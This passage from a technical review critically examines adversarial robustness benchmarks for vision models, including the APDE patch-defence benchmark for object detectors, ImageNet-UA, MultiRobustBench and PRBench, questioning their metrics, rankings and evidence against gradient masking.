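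NutNet and DIFFender rely on a model of clean images. NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, trained to rebuild only clean images well. NutNet masks whatever the autoencoder rebuilds badly. DIFFender uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) guided by text prompts to locate the patch and fill in the area it covers. *DiffPAD* (2024) criticises DIFFender for needing several compute-heavy runs of the generator and carefully prepared prompts. Either defence's model can cover too narrow a range of clean images, in which case the defence removes ordinary objects outside that range.

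Certified defences come with a proof that certain attacks must fail. ObjectSeeker divides the image along many horizontal and vertical lines, hides one side at a time, and runs the detector on the rest. If one of the hidden sides contains the whole patch, the detector gets a view that the attacker has not touched. The proof assumes limits on the size and number of patches. When DetectorGuard detects an attack, it only raises an alert, so the user still has no reliable object detection.

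### The APDE benchmark

Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared nine empirical and two certified defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. For this they built the APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation) dataset. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then pasted each type into 1,000 pictures from the public INRIA Person and MS COCO collections, producing 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. The only object class is people, and nearly all the attacks try to hide them from detectors.

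The attacker knows everything about the detector but computes the patch without the defence in place. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a worst case, which is true only for the undefended detector. The dataset tests defences against a fixed set of attacks.

The table gives AP for people, in percent, averaged over the 11 detectors. "Lowest" is the worst result for any attack on any detector.

| Defence | Mean under attack | Lowest under attack | Clean images |
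|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |

The top three differ by only 0.6 points under attack. NutNet's lowest score is far higher than the other defences' lowest scores, but it loses 3.3 points on clean images, while NAPGuard loses almost none. If AP can be averaged across clean and patched images roughly as accuracy can, NutNet beats NAPGuard overall only when more than 85% of images contain a patch. PAD is far too slow for live video.

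The scores in the "lowest" column are also too high. SAC scored 4.17 against a patch called AdvCloak, far below the 20.62 in the table, so the column evidently leaves out some of the benchmark's own attacks.

The figure of 30.74 without a defence is doubtful too. Another table in the paper lists five of the attacks separately, and their average without a defence is 51.92. If both tables cover the same detectors, the other three attacks in the main average would have to average below zero. Comparisons between defences are therefore safer than claims about how much any of them recovers.

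The two certified defences were tested on a smaller scale, against one attack, T-SEA. With YOLOv3 as the detector and one patch per scene, ObjectSeeker scored 69.16 and NutNet scored 87.42. This comparison doesn't measure the main benefit of a certified defence, because ObjectSeeker's proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

### Retraining on more kinds of patch

SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard all learn from example patches, so Zheng and colleagues retrained them on APDE's training images. They left out two hiding attacks, AdvCloak (the clothing pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*) and AdvTshirt (optimised for fabric that creases), to test how well the gains carry over to attacks missing from the training data. The table gives AP in percent before and after retraining.

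| Attack | In training data? | SAC | Adyolo | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Yes | 51.82 → 71.61 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 83.61 → 86.31 |
| TC-EGA | Yes | 58.16 → 71.36 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 68.51 → 85.30 |
| AdvPatch | Yes | 56.53 → 73.29 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 78.45 → 85.10 |
| GNAP | Yes | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
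| AdvCloak | No | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | No | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.09 points is the average of these 21 changes. Without SAC's 67.12-point gain on AdvCloak, the average would be 12.5 points.

That one result is still the most informative in the table, because only SAC's training data changed. SAC's near-total failure on AdvCloak must therefore have come mostly from the narrow set of patches in its original training. NAPGuard's gains of about 21 points on each of the two unseen attacks suggest the same, though less dramatically.

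SAC achieved most of its gain on AdvCloak even when trained on far fewer patch types than APDE contains. Zheng and colleagues also retrained it on GAP, an older dataset with 25 types and 9,266 images, and it scored 63.19. The difference was larger on AdvTshirt, where SAC scored 45.06 after training on GAP and 64.47 after training on APDE. APDE has both more types and more images than GAP, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A cleaner test would keep the number of training images fixed and vary only the number of types.

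Adyolo still scored only 22.36 on AdvCloak when trained on more varied data. The same data fixed the problem for SAC, so the cause must be Adyolo's design or training procedure, possibly because Adyolo uses the same network to find patches and people. A patch that stops YOLOv2 from reporting a person may also stop it from reporting the patch. The benchmark's results for an appearing attack, which makes a detector report a person who isn't there, fit this explanation. The patch was made for YOLOv2, and Adyolo misclassified it as a person. On five of six detectors, the attack was more successful with Adyolo than with no defence.

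*Adversarial YOLO* (2021) had reported much better results for Adyolo, which still identified people with 78.63% accuracy under unknown patches. Adyolo's designers chose these patches themselves, so they were "unknown" only in the sense that the training data did not include them, and they may have been quite similar to the patches it did include.

AdvCloak is also a fairly conventional attack, since it hides people from YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, as many of the training patches do. A patch that differs more from the training patches can defeat a retrained defence. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained SAC and a similar defence on adversarial patches in a driving simulator. They removed noisy patterns perfectly but failed to detect a camouflage pattern made of mosaic-like blocks.

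Attackers can also respond to retraining. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly hardened the detector YOLOv10 and then optimised new patches against it. Each round of hardening helped, but the detectors only partly recovered their performance against the next generation of patches. A fixed dataset contains only the first generation, so it cannot measure this effect.

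### Why a count of patch types says little

Of APDE's 94 types, 88 come from running eight attacks on each of the 11 detectors. Three of the eight are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch, and two are versions of AdvTexture. The remaining six types come from five other attacks. The 22 types that imitate natural pictures all show dogs.

These repetitions can decide a close ranking. On the five attacks the paper lists separately, PAD averages 76.49, NutNet 76.47 and NAPGuard 75.41. If we count T-SEA three times and TC-EGA (one of the AdvTexture versions) twice, and assume that the variants give the same scores as the originals, NAPGuard leads with 75.46, followed by PAD with 75.29 and NutNet with 74.82. The order changes because NAPGuard does best on T-SEA, which now counts for more.

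Distances between images are a better guide to variety. Zheng and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a standard network and compares the resulting features. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂,

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same means and covariances have a distance of zero. The table gives some distances from the paper's supplement for patches made against two detectors. GNAP and DM-NAP are the dog pictures, and the other three are abstract patterns.

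| Pair of attacks | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA and AdvPatch | 57 | 63 |
| T-SEA and TC-EGA | 75 | 163 |
| T-SEA and GNAP | 149 | 90 |
| GNAP and DM-NAP | 138 | 185 |
| TC-EGA and DM-NAP | 173 | 247 |

On Faster R-CNN, the three abstract patterns are close together, so a benchmark that has two of them gains little variety from the third. But on YOLOv2, T-SEA is closer to GNAP, a picture of a dog, than to TC-EGA. The same attack can therefore add a lot of variety on one detector and little on another. The distances are also somewhat related to which patches get past a defence. With NAPGuard protecting YOLOv2, AP was 72.87 under T-SEA and 68.44 under AdvPatch, but 47.48 under TC-EGA and 55.92 under DM-NAP.

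FID has limits, since its features come from a general image classifier and a defence may react to something else, but the number of patch types can be misleading. APRICOT has 60 types, more than twice as many as GAP, yet Adyolo did worse on both unseen attacks when trained on APRICOT than when trained on GAP. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT lowered its AP on AdvCloak from 52.21 to 43.85. APRICOT's patches make detectors report false objects and mostly appear small in the photograph, so training on them prepares a defence poorly for large patches that hide people.

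The benchmark's test of patch shapes also mixes shape with other differences, because each shape comes from a different attack. Zheng and colleagues conclude that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles because it draws rectangular boxes. In their table, however, it scores 74.09 on a dog-shaped patch and 52.21 on the rectangular AdvCloak, which is the hardest patch for all nine defences. The strength of the attack may therefore matter more than the shape of the patch.

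### Do naturalistic patches defeat the defences?

A naturalistic patch looks like an ordinary picture. GNAP and DM-NAP both search the inputs of an image generator for a picture that still fools the detector. In the benchmark, most defences barely raised AP against naturalistic patches. Zheng and colleagues argue that defences fail because these patches follow a different data distribution. Earlier work attributed the failure to the patches blending in with their surroundings at high spatial frequencies, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between naturalistic and other patches.

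But these patches did little damage to begin with. Without a defence, AP was 73.48 under GNAP and 71.23 under DM-NAP, compared with 33.89 to 44.41 under the three abstract attacks. Even a perfect defence could have gained only about 20 points. To allow for this, we can calculate

share recovered = (AP with defence − AP without) / (clean AP − AP without)

The table uses the average clean AP of 92.70 for every attack, so the percentages are approximate.

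| Attack | SAC | Adyolo | NAPGuard | DIFFender | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 22% | 35% | 76% | 20% | 56% | 66% |
| TC-EGA | 30% | 41% | 49% | 32% | 74% | 59% |
| AdvPatch | 31% | 40% | 69% | 30% | 65% | 59% |
| GNAP | 0% | 10% | 40% | −31% | 37% | 50% |
| DM-NAP | 1% | 4% | 13% | 4% | 47% | 62% |

PAD recovers about the same share of the damage from both kinds of patch, so its AP gains on naturalistic patches are small mostly because those patches did little damage. NutNet does somewhat worse on naturalistic patches. SAC and Adyolo almost completely fail on them, and the lack of room for improvement can't explain this. Both were trained on example patches, and retraining raised their scores on GNAP and DM-NAP by 6 to 8 points. Data distribution therefore explains the results well for defences trained on patches, but much less well for PAD.

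Stronger naturalistic patches exist. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which introduced DM-NAP, reports that a dog patch lowered the mAP of a small version of YOLOv4 to 8.45%. It also found that its patches got past SAC, possibly because SAC was trained on noise patches. *AdvLogo* (2024) describes dog pictures that work much better than an older type of naturalistic patch. On some detectors, AdvPatch does more damage than these pictures when there is no defence but less when SAC is active. A benchmark that selects attacks by their effect on undefended detectors can therefore leave out the attacks that do the most damage to defended detectors.

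A patch can also avoid notice by being faint. The barely visible patches in *IAP* (2025) succeeded 100% of the time against an image classifier protected by SAC, while no other patch attack in the comparison succeeded more than 11.6% of the time.

### Finding the patch and protecting the detector

Some designers judge a defence by how accurately it locates the patch, which is convenient because the tester knows exactly where the patch is. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap between the region a defence marks and the true patch, using intersection over union, as is done for detection boxes. NAPGuard located patches much better than any other defence, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate. The table averages the paper's results over the five separately listed attacks.

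| Defence | Overlap with the patch (%) | AP for people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 47.4 | 75.4 |
| NutNet | 26.9 | 76.5 |
| PAD | 22.1 | 76.5 |
| Adyolo | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| SAC | 15.1 | 61.0 |
| DIFFender | 10.0 | 59.7 |

The two measures can rank defences differently. Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels. One defence marks 8,000 of them and nothing else, for an overlap of 80%. Another marks the whole patch and 40,000 background pixels, for an overlap of 10,000/50,000, or 20%. The second defence removes the attack completely, and the detector may still find the person if enough of the body is visible. The first leaves 2,000 adversarial pixels in the image, which may be enough to hide the person.

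A designer who tunes a defence for overlap would prefer the first mask. This is overfitting to a metric, because the score improves without the defence protecting the person any better. The defences also located large patches more accurately than small ones but protected people less well against them, perhaps because a large patch does more harm and removing it leaves less of the person to detect.

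Location accuracy is still useful for identifying a poor defence, but not for choosing between good ones. The three defences with the highest overlap also protect best, and the other three come in the same order on both measures. Zheng and colleagues recommend using the AP of the attacked object because it agrees well with defence performance. The two agree almost by definition, since the defence is meant to let the detector find that object. AP is still the better choice because it measures whether the object was protected rather than how accurately the patch was located.

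### The 540-frame physical test

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 types of patch and photographed them with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from many angles. This produced 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch. Distance and light alone give 15 combinations, so the test can show broad trends but not how a given patch behaves in a given condition.

The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch directly, and they improved in brighter light. LGS and NAPGuard worked well on printed patches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences which do well on digital images are generally robust in the physical world too.

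PAD, which ranked second of nine on the digital images, is the exception. It still detected the printed patches, but it also often mistook people for patches and painted over them.

PAD's second cue may be part of the reason. A patch pasted into a JPEG photograph has a different compression history from the rest of the picture, and the benchmark stores its images as PNGs, which add no further loss that might hide the difference. When someone photographs a printed patch, the camera compresses the patch and the scene together. Jing and colleagues expect printed patches to differ in quality from their surroundings too, because of how the patches are made, but that difference is probably smaller. Nobody has tested how much of PAD's digital score depends on the compression cue.

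PAD also does worse on different digital images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested it on five datasets, several with high-resolution pictures. PAD lowered the attack's success by 3 to 6 points on three of them and raised it by 5 and 12 points on the other two. It often missed the patch, or marked buildings behind pedestrians instead. The paper suggests that PAD does well on INRIA because it was trained on that dataset, but PAD has no training stage. Its fixed settings may suit pictures like those in INRIA, which would be a kind of overfitting that can occur without training.

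### When an adaptive attack fails

The benchmark's adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, but PAD and DIFFender largely withstood them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model and DIFFender's randomness, which both make it hard to optimise a patch. They conclude that defences with complex or random components are relatively robust.

But difficulty with gradients may only be gradient masking. When Zheng and colleagues tested PAD, they did not compute gradients through SAM. They only required the patch to resemble its surroundings, which limits the attacker's choice of patterns and may weaken the attack. A stronger test would use BPDA to approximate the missing gradients. PAD might withstand this, but its score so far is weak evidence that it would.

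The case for DIFFender is weaker still. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild it because its published code was incomplete, and they attacked it with the same method its designers had used. DIFFender also had the lowest average of the nine defences before anyone adapted an attack to it, so it had less protection to lose.

Stronger attacks have already lowered the measured robustness of diffusion defences for image classifiers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The paper presented good results against the gradient-free Square Attack as direct evidence that the defence did not depend on gradient masking. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) then attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with more complete gradients and measured a robust accuracy of 46.84%, compared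 with 81.45% under BPDA. *ADBM* (2024) considers even the improved attacks insufficient.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that such defences resist attacks mainly through randomness and do not effectively remove the adversarial change. *TARO* (2026) measured 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard versions of the defence under an attack with smoother, low-frequency changes, though on only 64 images in each of three trials. These results show that randomness can make this type of defence look much stronger than it is, but they don't refute DIFFender, which handles patches rather than small changes to a whole image.

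Zheng and colleagues have a better argument for Jedi and Zmask. If a patch works because of high entropy or strong activation, an attacker who suppresses that property to escape the defence also weakens the patch. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) partly test this argument in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They added several defences to an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and designed adaptive attacks against each combination, using BPDA for SAC and Jedi. Two of the attacks use patches, and the other two, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, cover all of a person's clothing. The table gives AP in percent.

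| Added defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| SAC | 55.46 | 9.01 | 26.05 | 40.98 |
| Jedi | 72.04 | 30.17 | 28.59 | 40.65 |
| NAPGuard | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 |
| LGS | 63.27 | 35.41 | 44.63 | 44.10 |
| ASD | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Jedi adds 17 to 21 points against patches, even when the attacker adapts. But both Jedi and NAPGuard add almost nothing against clothing with adversarial patterns. A defence that looks for a distinct patch has little to find when the pattern covers the whole garment. *PBCAT* (2025) likewise found that adaptive clothing textures broke every defence in its comparison that did not use adversarial training.

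ASD, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, blurs regions with unusually strong patterns at several scales and leaves weaker patterns to the adversarially trained detector. They tried three adaptive attacks on it and report results for the most successful one, but ASD's lead needs independent confirmation.

APDE includes patterns from AdvTexture, but only as flat patches pasted onto people, so it could not reveal this weakness. Zheng and colleagues plan to test attacks printed on clothes and cars.

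## Testing against several and unforeseen attack types

Patterned clothing gets past defences that look for a separate patch. Similarly, an image classifier that resists one kind of change to a picture may fail on another that people barely notice.

### Why robustness does not carry over

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel breaks an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 at every sharp edge, where a white pixel may turn black and change by 255. To a person the picture looks the same, but adversarial training within that budget never covers it. Other small changes also fall outside the budget:

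- Spatial attacks such as StAdv and Elastic move each pixel a short distance and keep the movement smooth, so the picture looks slightly warped.
- ReColor replaces each colour with a nearby one and gives neighbouring pixels similar colour changes.
- JPEG attacks alter the frequency values that JPEG compression computes for each small block of the image. Changing one value sends a faint ripple across the whole block.

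Robustness does carry over in part. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasing ℓ∞ budgets. They tested each network on ℓ∞ attacks and on six other attacks, including Elastic, JPEG and simulated fog. For each attack they used six strengths and calculated

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training on that attack)

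A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as networks trained on the attack itself.

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at 4/255 triples the score on attacks other than ℓ∞. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 adds 6.5 points on ℓ∞ attacks but loses 4.7 points on the others. Lower clean accuracy probably explains some of that loss, but a leaderboard based only on ℓ∞ attacks would still rank the 16/255 network above the 8/255 one.

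### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues called their benchmark ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen adversaries". A later revision under the same title, which cites work from 2023, has a larger set of attacks. In this version, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, provide 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and use eight for the main score:

- JPEG and Elastic, as described above
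- Wood, which overlays concentric rings like the grain of wood
- Glitch, which greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar
- Gabor, which covers parts of the image with wave-like noise
- Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons
- Pixel, which makes some blocks of the image coarser than others
- Snow, which adds snowflakes and adjusts the intensity of each one

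Every attack has the form x′ = A(x, δ), where δ is a set of adjustable values, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The attacker has white-box access and uses PGD to search for the δ that most misleads the model, within a limit ε on the size of δ. Designers are not allowed to use the eight core attacks while building a defence, but they may tune it on the other 11.

The limits on δ are not comparable across attacks. At medium strength, for example, ε is 0.05 for Wood and 15 for Snow. In the first version, Kang and colleagues matched the attacks by difficulty, choosing strengths at which adversarially trained networks had about the same accuracies as under ℓ∞ attacks. They then divided by those accuracies, as in the formula above. Kaufmann and colleagues instead set a low, medium and high strength for each attack and tested the medium one on human raters, who correctly identified 95.4%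 of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. For Glitch, the raters identified only 80.2% of images correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous.

This check establishes that most of the images are still recognisable, but not that the attacks are equally hard for a model. The main score, UA2, doesn't correct for difficulty either. It is the plain average

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ accuracy under each core attack at medium strength

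The table gives some of the results, in percent. The last column is the model's lowest accuracy under any of the eight attacks. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer pretrained without labels, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |
| Vision transformer, ℓ∞ training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) |
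| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 (Kaleidoscope) |

ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measured ℓ∞ robustness but a higher UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen attacks is distinct from ℓ∞ robustness, although the two are correlated among adversarially trained models.

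They also recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training, based partly on the ResNet-50 scores of 13.9% for ℓ2 and 10.0% for ℓ∞. But the JPEG attack accounts for the whole difference. Under JPEG, the ℓ2-trained network keeps 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. The first version's results also favoured ℓ2 training, with a best mean score of 50.7 against 42.3, but that mean includes JPEG too.

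DINOv2's first place is doubtful for another reason. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD falls only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255, and gradient masking is a likely cause of so small a drop. Two of AutoAttack's components lowered DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at every budget tested, whereas at 4/255 they lowered the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so they may be missing errors in DINOv2 too. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest AutoAttack as a future comparison, but it handles only ℓp budgets (limits on pixel distances such as ℓ∞ and ℓ2), so someone would have to build stronger searches for Snow, Wood and the other core attacks.

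### Average or worst case

Suppose defence A has accuracies of 70%, 70% and 10% under three types of attack, and defence B has 45% under each. A has the higher average accuracy (50% versus 45%), but B has the higher worst-case accuracy (45% versus 10%).

The better choice depends on how attackers behave. If a share w of attacks is of the third type and the rest are of the first two, A's expected accuracy is (70 − 60w)%, which equals B's 45% when w is about 42%. A is therefore better against attackers who don't know the defence, unless they use the third type more often than that. Attackers who know that A is in use will always choose the third type, and B is then far better.

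If attackers can also choose a different attack for each image, B's accuracy could fall as low as zero, because the 45% of images it classifies correctly may be different under each attack.

Correcting for the difficulty of each attack can also change the ranking. Suppose the best known accuracies on the three attacks are 90%, 90% and 50%. As percentages of these, A scores 78, 78 and 20, and B scores 50, 50 and 90. B now also has the higher average, 63 to 59, because its 45% accuracy on the third attack is close to the best known result of 50%.

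### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranks defences both ways. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, StAdv, Elastic, ReColor, two versions of JPEG, and attacks limited by LPIPS distance. LPIPS compares two images by their features inside a trained network, which matches human judgement better than pixel distances do.

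For a model h and an attack P, let acc(h, P) be the model's accuracy and acc*(P) the best accuracy any model could reach. The two summary scores, called competitiveness ratios, are

average score = 100 × mean over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

worst-case score = 100 × minimum over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

The best possible accuracy is unknown, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training small ResNet-18 networks on each attack. They include clean images as one more condition. The table gives the top three models in each ranking.

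| Ranking | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Meta-noise generator, extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | ℓ2 training, synthetic images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | Meta-noise generator | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | LPIPS training with variation regularisation | 72.47 | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | LPIPS training | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Manifold regularisation | 72.14 | 2.47 |

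The meta-noise generator trains on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, picking one at random for each image. Variation regularisation penalises a model for giving different outputs on two attacked versions of the same image. Manifold regularisation uses random changes instead of adversarial images.

The top three models in the worst case rank fourth to sixth on average, and they have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models. Dai and colleagues stress that every model's worst-case accuracy is below the 10% expected from random guessing. Spatial attacks are generally the hardest. The best average score of any model is 38.48 against Elastic and 50.35 against StAdv.

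The worst-case scores are so close to zero that their order means little. If the same attack is worst for the top two models, the gap between 3.30 and 3.04 corresponds to at most 26 of the 10,000 test images. The scores also depend on the strongest setting in the suite. The ℓ∞ attacks go up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and in the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues some images had already changed their apparent class at 8/255. A lower maximum might spread the scores out and rank the models differently.

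The average is also biased, because 60 of the 180 attacks use the three distance measures used to train the meta-noise generator. Only 15 of those 60 fall within the training budgets. The other 45, a quarter of the suite, test the leader against stronger versions of familiar attacks rather than unfamiliar ones.

Dai and colleagues found that training LPIPS-trained models for more epochs raised their average score but lowered their worst-case score because of the Elastic attack. In a separate experiment, training with a million synthetic images raised the average score of one model to 69.14, above every entry on the leaderboard, but left its worst-case score about the same. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than larger networks, although larger networks usually score higher on RobustBench. Dai and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit more to the attacks used in training.

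### PRBench and random changes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark from November 2025, ask how often a model fails when nobody is choosing the change. They define the probabilistic robustness of an image x with correct label y as

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

where f is the model and δ is random noise of at most γ per pixel value. They average this over the test images and estimate it from 100 random draws per image.

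Random and worst-case changes of the same size have very different effects. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the worst-case change moves the output by εmn, because all n shifts push it the same way. Under uniform random noise, most of the shifts cancel, and the output typically moves by only εm√(n/3) if all the weights have size m. The worst-case change therefore moves the output √(3n) times as far, which is 96 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values.

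Probabilistic robustness is the right measure for random noise, such as grain from a camera sensor, but a poor guide to how a model will perform against an attacker who can search for errors. Even an attacker who only tries random changes benefits from repetition. If 0.1% of random changes to an image fool the model, an attacker who submits 1,000 random versions has a 63% chance of fooling it at least once.

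The benchmark covers 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. It mainly compares adversarial training with training on random noise. The table gives results in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR, γ = 0.03 | PR, γ = 0.08 | All images, γ = 0.03 | All images, γ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 76.19 | 92.6 | 72.3 |
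| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 90.92 | 93.3 | 85.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32 | – | 99.41 | 96.22 | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 97.89 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 98.13 | 86.1 | 84.7 |

AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that searches for whole regions of errors instead of single errors. The network trained on uniform noise shows how robustness to random changes differs from robustness to adversarial attacks, since it withstands 99.12% of random changes at the smaller radius but never withstands AutoAttack.

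Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness (PR) "for free", and they suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. Their PR scores support this, but the scores count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. A model can therefore raise its PR by misclassifying difficult images without noise, because those images are then excluded. They defend this exclusion by arguing that keeping a wrong answer under noise is not a useful kind of robustness.

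That is a good reason to give such images no credit, but not to leave them out. The last two columns multiply PR by clean accuracy, which gives the share of all images and noise draws that the model gets right both with and without noise. By this measure, adversarial training is about 9 points worse than ordinary training at the smaller radius. At 0.08 it beats ordinary training but loses to both kinds of noise training. It clearly beats training on uniform noise only at 0.12, by 79.5% to 66.4%, and there it is level with training on Gaussian noise. It also takes 30 seconds per epoch, compared with 3 for uniform noise, so it has substantial drawbacks for someone who faces noise and no attacker.

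Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar reversal with their own attacks. When they left the snowflakes, rings and polygons at random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the ℓ2-trained one 43.2%. After PGD optimised the settings, the ordinary model scored 1.6% and the ℓ2-trained one 13.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also report the share of images whose failure rate is at most 1%. They estimate each image's rate from 100 draws, so it is imprecise. An image with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of failing no more than once and so passing.

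### When an unforeseen attack becomes public

An attack stops being unforeseen once someone publishes it. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid designers to use the eight core attacks, but the code is public, and a leaderboard can't show whether a designer obeyed the rule. A designer can also adapt to the attacks without training on them, by choosing the training method with the highest UA2. This counts as knowing the attacks under Dai and colleagues' definition, which includes in a designer's knowledge every attack that influenced the choice of model.

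A defender of broad suites could reply that this matters less than it would for a single attack. A trick that stops warping won't stop snow, so a designer who covers eight or nine different attacks must build something more general, whatever the motive. The results on retraining with varied patches support this. The reply holds only if covering more attacks is difficult, a high score requires covering all of them, and no shortcut defeats them together.

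Training against several attacks adds only modest computing time if the designer picks one attack at random for each image, as the meta-noise generator does. At the settings of Kaufmann and colleagues, the eight core attacks take 740 gradient steps per image in total, compared with 50 for the ℓ∞ attack, so training on all eight for every image would take about 15 times as many steps. Picking one at random lowers the average to 92.5 steps, less than twice as many as the ℓ∞ attack takes.

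A model can also achieve a high average without covering every attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores zero under the JPEG attack. If training raised that score to 52.6%, matching the ℓ∞-trained vision transformer, and its other scores stayed the same, its UA2 would rise from 19.2% to 25.8%. On MultiRobustBench, the ℓ2-trained model came within 2.3 points of the top average, although only four of the 180 attacks fell within its training budget.

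A model could also score well on the suite without being robust. The eight core attacks change the image in very different ways, but they all search with PGD, so a model that masks its gradients could make them all fail. DINOv2's results under AutoAttack suggest that this can happen unintentionally. A suite therefore needs several search methods as well as several kinds of image change.

The reply is much stronger for the worst-case score, because a designer can't raise a minimum by improving a model against one easy attack. After years of work on multiple attacks, none of the 16 models in MultiRobustBench scored above 3.30. That fits the claim that broad coverage is hard, although the suite's extreme attack strengths also lower the scores.

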